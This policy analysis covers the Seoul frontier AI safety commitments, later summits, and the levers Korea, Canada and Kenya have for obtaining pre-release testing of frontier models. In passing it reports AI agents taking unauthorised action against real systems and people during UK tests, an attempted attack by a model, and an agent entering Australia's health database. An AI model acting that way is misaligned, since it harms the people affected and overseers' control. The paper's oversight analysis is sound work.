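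### The Seoul commitments

Korea and Britain jointly hosted the second AI summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later.

Each company promised to assess the risks of its models throughout their life, including before training. It would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable unless reduced, and explain what it would do if a model came near them. If it could not keep the risk below a threshold, it would not develop or release the model. The companies were to publish frameworks explaining this by the next summit, in February 2025.

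The companies set their own thresholds. They promised to take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate, but that promise gave Korea no particular right to be consulted about OpenAI's limits.

By December 2025 twelve of the twenty had published a framework, according to a count by METR, an American organisation that evaluates models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had one before the Seoul summit, so the summit did not prompt those. Naver published its framework within a month of the summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the first half of February 2025, as the deadline arrived, and xAI published a draft at the same time. That timing is good evidence that the commitment changed what these companies did.

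Keeping to a framework was harder. In 2025 sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety testing. Google said it was honouring them, and no body was responsible for deciding who was right. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless adequate safeguards were ready, arguing that stopping would achieve little if its competitors carried on. The most demanding Seoul commitment, to stop if the risk is too high, was therefore weaker in 2026 than it had looked in 2024.

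The duty to publish has been more successful, because California and the EU have since written similar requirements into their rules. Britain had asked developers for written safety policies before Bletchley and helped negotiate the commitments, so Korea's separate contribution is hard to identify. As hosts, the two governments gave the companies a deadline and a public occasion, and brought in developers from China and the United Arab Emirates as well as two from Korea.

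### From Paris to Geneva

France, the next host, had other priorities. It called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and concentrated on investment, jobs and public benefits. About sixty countries, including China, signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused. The Seoul frameworks were due at this summit, but the statement did not assess them.

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and put development and access to AI first. More than eighty countries and organisations endorsed its declaration, including the United States and China. India won the support of these two with a text that committed them to little. Developers also made voluntary commitments to share aggregate data on how people use AI and to improve tests in more languages. The commitment on languages matters to India and fits the joint test's findings about grading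 in different languages.

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. It has no frontier developer and does not belong to the network of institutes, but it can decide whether the Seoul commitments return to the agenda. It could, for instance, ask each signatory for its current framework and a list of changes since 2024, and publish the replies side by side. This would not require agreement between Washington and Beijing. Each host so far has introduced a new set of commitments, and companies have had little reason to expect questions about the earlier ones.

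### Can a middle power act as broker?

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues more ambitiously that a third state with technical ability, trusted institutions and ties to both the United States and China could gain influence by certifying, translating or mediating between them, since neither can reliably verify the other's claims. Tran expects AI models to remain opaque because their size makes them hard to explain, companies protect their secrets, and governments treat details as security matters. Regulators therefore turn from explaining the model to checking the process around it through audits, certificates and disclosure, which a trusted third state could help provide.

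Tran finds three versions of this strategy. Korea delays and hedges, avoiding full commitment to either side while its chips make it valuable to both. Singapore aligns selectively, working with different partners on different subjects and building procedures that fit several countries' rules. India changes how others define the problem, as when it used its 2023 G20 presidency to give development more weight in discussions of AI.

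The Korean case is the least convincing, because it is mostly about selling chips. Tran's main evidence is that Washington let Samsung and SK hynix keep supplying American equipment to their factories in China. Tran acknowledges that this depended on American discretion. The United States announced in August 2025 that it would withdraw those open-ended permissions, and later replaced them with yearly approvals. Tran also cites Korea's place in the top tier of an American plan for AI chip exports, but Washington cancelled that plan in May 2025 before its main rules took effect. Korea gained useful time for its companies, but it did not change a rule about AI models. Park (2026) reports in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* that Korea sped up work on its own model for cybersecurity after losing access to Anthropic's models in June 2026.

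Singapore fits the theory better. Its software and starter kit are in the network's guidance, and it led the joint test. It also got more than 100 experts from universities, companies and governments to agree on research priorities at its AI safety conference, according to the Singapore AISI's *International Joint Testing Exercise*. At New Delhi, India got the United States and China to accept the same text. But Tran gives no case in which either power relied on a third country to verify the other's models, and the two governments set up their incident channel without an intermediary.

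A broker also has to know something that the two sides don't, but a middle power's institute can examine an unreleased American model only if the developer agrees. The developer can limit what testers see or give them too little time. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a related point in its title, at a time when several companies have promised to let outsiders examine their operations. Even early access can't reveal every risk. A researcher who knows the British institute explains in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that some risks appear only once people are using a model.

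Dependence on access may also make a government cautious. Araujo and colleagues report criticism that institutes' closeness to industry could affect their impartiality. Britain has the best access of any middle power, and in December 2026 it ruled out its own AI law, partly because it feared losing access to the most advanced models, as 진 reports. There is no evidence that UK AISI softened a finding for this reason. In July it disclosed nineteen cases in which agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems or people during its tests, and in October it published an investigation of an attempted attack by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The institute has been frank about the dangers, but it could not have delayed the companies' next releases.

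Schwab and colleagues found that nearly all the evaluation bodies in the twenty jurisdictions they studied lack the power to act on their findings. The EU's AI Office is the main exception. British testers can get a developer to fix a fault when the repair is cheap and the fault is embarrassing. If they found that a model was too dangerous to release, they would have to persuade the company or the US government to stop it.

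Openly released models offer a better opportunity to a state that wants to act as a broker, because nobody needs permission to test them. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese. In September 2025 the American institute published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Beijing could easily dismiss that evaluation as the work of a rival. The same finding from Singapore or Korea would be harder to dismiss, provided that the testers also published unfavourable results about American models.

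Korea could also connect its institute to the science ministry, which can order suspensions under the AI Basic Act. If the law required the ministry to respond publicly to serious findings, for example within a month, developers would have a reason to take the institute's tests seriously. But six evaluators would struggle to produce evidence that could withstand a challenge from a large company.

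## Choosing a strategy: Korea and Canada

Korea and Canada can each test a frontier model once it is on sale, but by then criminals can buy it too. Suppose both governments want outside testers to examine every frontier model before release and foreign governments to receive the results in time to prepare. Each has to work out who can grant these requests, which levers might persuade them, what drawbacks using those levers would have, which partners it needs and what to do if they refuse.

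### What American testing leaves out

Much of the testing already happens. By May 2026 the US government had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In August officials met technology companies to settle the details of the voluntary review created by the June executive order. The review will cover only "closed" models, which developers keep on their own servers (TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026)).

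Foreign governments have no right to see the results. Britain had received early access because developers chose to give it, and in September that arrangement proved unreliable. On the 22nd, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relays a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had responded to Kelly's questions before publication.

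Korea and Canada could ask that, seven days before a release, the American institute or the developer send partner institutes a summary of which version it tested, which dangerous abilities it found and whether the safeguards held. This request is quite small, and the test questions and logs could stay in the United States. A promise from OpenAI or Anthropic would not be enough, because Washington can ask them to wait. But Washington could grant the request without Congress, since it runs the review under an executive order.

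Even if Washington agreed, the agreement would not cover Chinese models. Chinese developers release many of their strongest models openly, and nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so testing before release matters even more for them. Neither Korea nor Canada has an obvious way to get Beijing to agree to such testing, so both would have to test Chinese models on the day they appear.

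### Korea's money, model programme and alliance

Korea spends heavily on its own models. In 2025 the science ministry picked five teams to compete to build a "sovereign" model, one that Koreans design and train from scratch. The target was at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). Naver, the country's best-known developer, was eliminated because its model used an image-reading component from Alibaba's Qwen.

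In the second round, the ministry eliminated a start-up called Motif because evaluators found its model less usable than the others. Yet Motif had scored 47 on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while its three rivals (LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage) scored between 31 and 37 (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The three remaining teams each receive rented processors worth about 40 billion won ($30 million) for six months (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*).

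By October the government had acknowledged that newer foreign models had changed the competition. It will still choose two finalists, though the decision has moved to February, and it plans to start a separate frontier project in March 2027. The state will invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in that project, including 3.9 trillion for 10,000 Nvidia processors, and companies must match the money (Nam 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). Officials say the goal is to compete with the leading Chinese open models. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants a clearer goal, because "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different" (quoted in Lee 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

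The frontier project's budget and ownership both matter to the testing plan. The project will receive about 170 times the 27.4 billion won that Korea plans to spend on AI safety and trust in 2027, so moving 1% of its money to safety would nearly triple the safety budget. The government also plans to hold shares in the project, which would give it a financial reason to resist foreign testers when the project's model is due for release.

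Korea's security needs limit how hard it can push on AI rules. The United States keeps about 28,500 troops in the country to deter North Korea. Korea also depends on trade with both China and the United States, which each bought just under a fifth of its exports in 2024. After Korea agreed in 2016 to host an American missile defence system, China stopped group tours, and the number of Chinese visitors roughly halved in 2017. In 2025 Korea promised to invest $350 billion in the United States to get a tariff of 15% instead of 25%. *Between Giants* (Kong, 2026) recommends that Korea adjust its alliance with the United States, protect itself from Chinese coercion and find more partners.

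### Does alignment give Seoul leverage?

*Governing AI in the Shadow of Giants* (Draudt-Véjares and Lee, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment analysis, argues that Seoul aligns with Washington to build leverage. Korean companies supply memory for Nvidia's processors, make chips for Tesla and plan to build robots in Georgia. As American companies come to rely on them at several stages of the industry, Korea becomes harder to replace, and its government can bargain for security commitments and access to technology. In October 2025 the two governments agreed to cooperate on AI hardware, models, software, applications and standards. Nvidia also pledged 260,000 processors to Korea by 2030.

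Draudt-Véjares and Lee see several risks in this strategy. More than half of the national power company's grid projects are behind schedule, which could delay the data centres. Korea is also trying to build its own models while tying its companies more closely to American ones. If the United States withdrew from the region or drove harder bargains, Korea could end up locked into American systems or without a reliable partner.

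Their case is convincing on access to processors but much weaker on rules. They describe the leverage as potential and give no example of Korea using it to change an American policy on AI. Two months after they published, Washington cut off access to Anthropic's most capable models for everyone abroad, including Samsung. A supplier gains leverage from being able to withhold what it supplies, and each new commitment to the American side makes Korea less likely to do so. Tran describes a Korea that keeps its options open, which would solve this problem, but that account fits recent events less well because Korea has joined Pax Silica.

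Alignment does give Korea meetings where it can make requests. The 2025 agreement already covers standards, so Korean officials could propose the seven-day notice at those meetings without creating a new body.

### Korea's levers, ranked

The levers are listed from most to least useful for this aim, judged mainly by their effect. Any lever that the Korean government would not dare to use goes at the bottom.

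| Lever | Effect | Cost | Speed | Dependence on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask for notice under the US technology agreement | High: Washington controls early access | Low to moderate: Korea must offer something in return | Months: the agreement exists | High: Washington can refuse |
| 2. Build a stronger testing institute | Moderate: good findings earn access but no right to it | Low: 1% of the frontier project would pay for it | One to two years: testers are scarce | Moderate: developers control unreleased models |
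| 3. Set conditions on public purchases | Moderate: sellers must show results, but can decline the contract | Low: ministries may wait longer for new models | About a year: Korea already prefers certified products | Low: Korea writes its own contracts |
| 4. Require testing in the AI Basic Act | Moderate: it covers every seller, but a developer could skip Korea | High: users may lose models and Washington may retaliate | One to two years: parliament must amend the law | High: one market is too small to persuade a developer |
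| 5. Withhold memory chips | Uncertain: the main buyers are chip designers, not model developers | Very high: lost sales and damage to the alliance | Slow: buyers hold stocks and contracts | High: Micron must not fill the gap |

Korea could make its request more attractive by offering expertise on North Korean hackers that American testers lack. Its security agencies have long experience with the hackers, so its institute could test whether a new model would help them, then share the results with Washington. That would give American officials a reason to send Korea the model or a summary early. Six evaluators could not do this alongside their other work, so hiring has to start at the same time as the diplomacy.

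Japan and Britain would be better partners than China for this aim. Japan's institute has a memorandum with Anthropic, and Britain has more experience of pre-release testing than any other middle power. *The Republic of Korea Is a Key Partner for the United States* (Harold, 2025) credits Korea with the soft power to help shape global standards, and an opinion article in The Korea Times argues that Korea should bring governments together because nobody would suspect it of seeking dominance. Korea did this in Seoul in 2024, with some success. But the White House decided on early access in September without an international meeting, and another summit in Korea would not by itself reverse that decision.

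If Washington refuses, Korea can use government purchasing instead. It could bar ministries and public hospitals from using a new model until its own institute or a partner has spent perhaps two weeks testing the version on sale. Korea would get the results later than it wanted, but the restriction would protect the most sensitive users and give developers a commercial reason to share results earlier. Amending the AI Basic Act makes more sense once Japan, Canada or the EU is ready to pass the same requirement.

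### Canada's narrower laws

Canada first tried a broad law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the government introduced in 2022. It would have placed duties on "high-impact" systems but left that term to be defined in later regulations. The bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. David Lametti, a former justice minister and now ambassador to the United Nations, said in November 2026 that the bill had been "edging more towards the European model", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*.

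The Council's article, based on an interview with Lametti, describes three parts to the new approach: computing power and companies under Canadian control, laws against particular harms, and coalitions on particular issues. Lametti does not want Canada to rely on the giant American cloud companies. He calls the gap in computing power between a handful of companies and every government "the real digital divide". The gap is visible in Canada, where Meta has committed C$13 billion to one data centre in Alberta, while the federal government has committed C$2 billion to computing for the whole country.

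*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published in June 2026, promises new privacy and online safety laws and legal tools against deepfakes. For frontier models, it relies on cooperation. It offers C$50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the same amount as the institute's original five-year budget. It also includes an apparently voluntary certificate for trustworthy products and a promise to work with frontier companies. None of these measures requires a developer to let anyone test a model before release.

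Critics disagree about whether that is a mistake. Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks* praises the strategy's respect for clear and reviewable rules, but notes that it names no oversight authority for private companies and warns that voluntary promises may give way under commercial pressure. Earlier in the year, the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning research institute, criticized Canada for going to the New Delhi summit without a functioning AI law. The centre also attributed part of Ottawa's caution to pressure from US industry. Ten American technology lobby groups had sent US trade negotiators 260 complaints about rules in more than 40 countries, and Canada was among the main targets.

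CIGI's *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It* argues the opposite, that Canada's market is too small to make foreign developers change and that extra rules would fall on Canadian companies, 85% of which have fewer than ten employees. Both objections are fair for a broad law, but the second hardly applies to a testing law limited to frontier models, because companies that small do not train them. Ottawa could pass such a law within its policy of targeting particular harms. The more likely obstacle is the United States, which bought about three-quarters of Canada's goods exports in 2024 and had already forced Canada to drop its digital services tax.

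A testing law would also need careful wording. The North American trade agreement that took effect in 2020 prevents Canada from demanding source code as a condition of sale, except in specific investigations and similar cases. A law that required test results would probably comply, but the United States might still retaliate.

### Scientists, Cohere and Carney's experience

Canada has many people who understand these models. It has three national AI institutes, Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montréal and the Vector Institute in Toronto, and Yoshua Bengio's non-profit LawZero is developing AI to oversee agents built by companies. The strategy directs the institutes mainly towards training, start-ups and helping businesses use AI. Seconding even a dozen of their researchers to the safety institute would help testing more than issuing another statement of principles.

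Cohere is a more complicated asset. The strategy describes it as one of a handful of frontier model companies in the world, although outside estimates put its models below California's threshold. In 2024, Ottawa agreed to put up to C$240 million towards Cohere's computing capacity, in a data centre run by the American company CoreWeave. Cohere could supply ministries and banks with a substitute if Washington cut off access again, but it cannot tell Canada what an unreleased OpenAI model can do.

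Canada could still set an example. Cohere has signed the Paris Call, so Canada could ask it to give its next model to British and Korean testers before release and to publish a summary. The burden would be small, and Canada could then show American developers a working procedure.

Prime Minister Mark Carney has experience turning voluntary procedures into rules. He chaired the Financial Stability Board from 2011 to 2018. In 2015 the board set up a task force of companies and investors to decide what businesses should disclose about their climate risks. The task force published a voluntary format two years later, and Britain and New Zealand then made reporting based on it compulsory for many large companies.

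The Paris Call needs similar work, because its signatories promised to publish test findings in a standard format without agreeing on one. Carney could ask the companies and institutes that signed to draft it, then propose that willing governments require it. But this method had limits in his old job. The US securities regulator adopted a climate disclosure rule only in 2024 and stopped defending it in court the next year. Carney would also have less leverage over AI companies, because no Canadian official supervises Anthropic, whereas the board's members supervised many of the companies concerned.

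### Canada's levers, ranked

Canada's most useful new arrangement is with Britain. On 13 October the two governments renewed their AI security partnership, which covers sharing information about frontier risks, including through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), but this wording does not commit either side to a test.

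| Lever | Effect | Cost | Speed | Dependence on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test jointly with Britain | Moderate to high: Britain has experience and some early access | Low: the institute can use its present budget | Months: the partnership exists | High: Britain needs access and permission to share |
| 2. Draft the Paris Call's reporting format | Moderate: two frontier developers have promised results, but no date | Low: mostly researchers' time | About a year: many signatories must agree | High: companies choose what to publish |
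| 3. Set conditions on public purchases | Low to moderate: federal contracts are a small part of developers' sales | Low: some purchases take longer | About a year: ministries can change new contracts | Low: Canada writes them |
| 4. Pass a short testing law | Low alone, higher if other markets match it | High: most exports go to the United States | Two years or more: Ottawa has no bill ready | High: it needs partners with larger markets |
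| 5. Build up Cohere | Low for this aim: it supplies a substitute, not test results | High: computing is expensive | Years: Cohere must catch up | High: it needs foreign chips and private investors |

Testing with Britain comes first because it could produce a result soonest, but it fails if the US government keeps new models from British testers. Canada therefore needs to make the request to Washington jointly with Britain, and preferably with Australia, whose health statistics database an OpenAI agent entered in 2026. American officials could still refuse, but they would find it hard to argue that these three governments can't keep test summaries secret, because all three already share more sensitive information with the United States through intelligence channels.

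If they refuse, Canada can continue with the reporting format and use its own contracts. An article in Policy Options, a Canadian policy magazine, recommends that Canada work with allied cloud companies while keeping legal control and audit rights, instead of trying to build everything at home. An audit right could cover the latest test results for each version a ministry uses. Such a right would cost less than a national champion and bring Canada closer to the aim.

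CIGI's *Canada's AI Strategy Is Missing a Foreign Policy* criticizes the June strategy for treating AI largely as a domestic economic matter. This is somewhat unfair, because the strategy has a chapter on alliances, including an alliance with Germany that is meant to develop shared evaluation standards. But most of that chapter concerns investment, computing and markets for Canadian companies, and it leaves out what Canada would ask of Washington on unreleased models.

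### What Korea and Canada could exchange

Canada has its G7 membership, the Paris Call, British testing partners and well-known scientists. Korea has a law that covers frontier models and requires large foreign developers to appoint a local representative, and it has a place in the supply chain that American officials value. Canada could bring Korea into its work with Britain and help train new evaluators. In return, Korea could share its Korean-language tests of AI agents and its experience of North Korean hacking with Canadian institutes. It could also write the shared reporting format into its rules for certified products, so that the format would apply in a second market before Canada had passed any law.

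A joint request to Washington would be harder. Korea wants closer ties with the American AI industry, while The Star's *Wary of Americans, Canada bets on its own AI* (2026) reports that the United States is "notably absent" from Canada's vision for AI. Carney insists that American companies can remain partners, but Korea may not want its modest request for a test summary to look like part of a Canadian campaign for independence from the United States. The two governments could instead submit the same text separately.

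Secrecy rules could also prevent Canada from sharing a warning about an unreleased model with Korea. Korea, unlike Canada, is not in the Five Eyes, and intelligence agencies normally need permission from whoever supplied a secret before passing it on. An agreement between the two countries should therefore cover results they get directly from developers or from their own tests, and exclude intelligence.

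Korea and Canada will also compete. Canada plans to export Cohere's models to countries that want an alternative to American suppliers, and a Korean company with a successful frontier model would seek some of the same customers. Each government will be tempted to write a test its own company passes easily. They could reduce that temptation by having each country's testers examine the other's models.

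### Signs that the plan is failing

*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the September leaders' call, which Carney signed, asked for mandatory testing of frontier AI. Korea and Canada could measure progress better by recording, for each launch, whether an outside institute tested the model before release, how many days before release a foreign government received the results, and whether those results included anything unfavourable. If the answers are still mostly "no" and "none" after another year of summits, the meetings are not working.

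Access can also shrink after a government has won it. In June 2026, before the British case, OpenAI confined the limited release of a new model to the United States (Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026)). Sam Altman told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report that the administration also decides which partners can use new models early, though the White House calls the arrangement voluntary. An institute may lose access less visibly, by getting two days with a model instead of ten, or by getting an older version. It should publish how long it had with the model and what it could examine.

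Partners may also exempt their own companies. Korea might excuse the company it part-owns because its model serves national security, or Canada might excuse Cohere because it is small. A model well below the frontier can reasonably face lighter tests, but the threshold should be the same for everyone, and the partners should agree on it before anyone's model is due for testing. Open models need particular attention because the American review leaves them out and both Korea and Canada want to promote them.

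A government needs to decide in advance how much failure it will accept. Korea, for example, could wait through two major releases for Washington to provide a summary. If it received none for either release, it would move its staff from negotiations to release-day testing and bring its purchasing conditions into force.

### If the state is Kenya

Kenya has no memory industry, G7 seat or national model developer, and its income per head is less than a tenth of Korea's. It could not afford Korea's testing plan, and a developer would not run new tests to stay in its market. Suppose the tests cost $1 million, and a developer makes $2 million a year in Kenya and sees a one-in-ten chance that the government will enforce a testing law. Refusing to test costs the developer an expected $200,000, so it will not run the tests.

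Kenya could instead ask for a copy of any test summary the developer has already given another government. If sending it and answering questions costs $50,000, the developer has a reason to comply. This works only after larger states have obtained the summaries, so Kenya has an interest in those states succeeding. Kenya should ask them now to let other members of the network of AI safety institutes receive the results.

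Kenya wrote fraud tasks for the network's joint test, and few richer members could check whether an AI agent behaves safely in Kiswahili. A small Kenyan team could specialise in Kiswahili testing and in mobile phone fraud. More than 30 million people in Kenya use the payment service M-Pesa, and the central bank could require banks and payment companies to show test results for the AI they buy. That would be easier to enforce than a law aimed at a developer in California.

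Priorities would also change. Open models can be a cheap way for Kenyan companies to build products, and Kenya can test them without permission, so it may gain more from testing them than from early news of an expensive American model. Kenya has perhaps two or three officials to spare, so it would do better to follow the network closely than to send someone to every summit. It could share the work with Nigeria and South Africa, which have larger economies. A country as small as Namibia might not have even one official to spare, and would need a regional body to collect the summaries and explain what they mean for its banks and hospitals.
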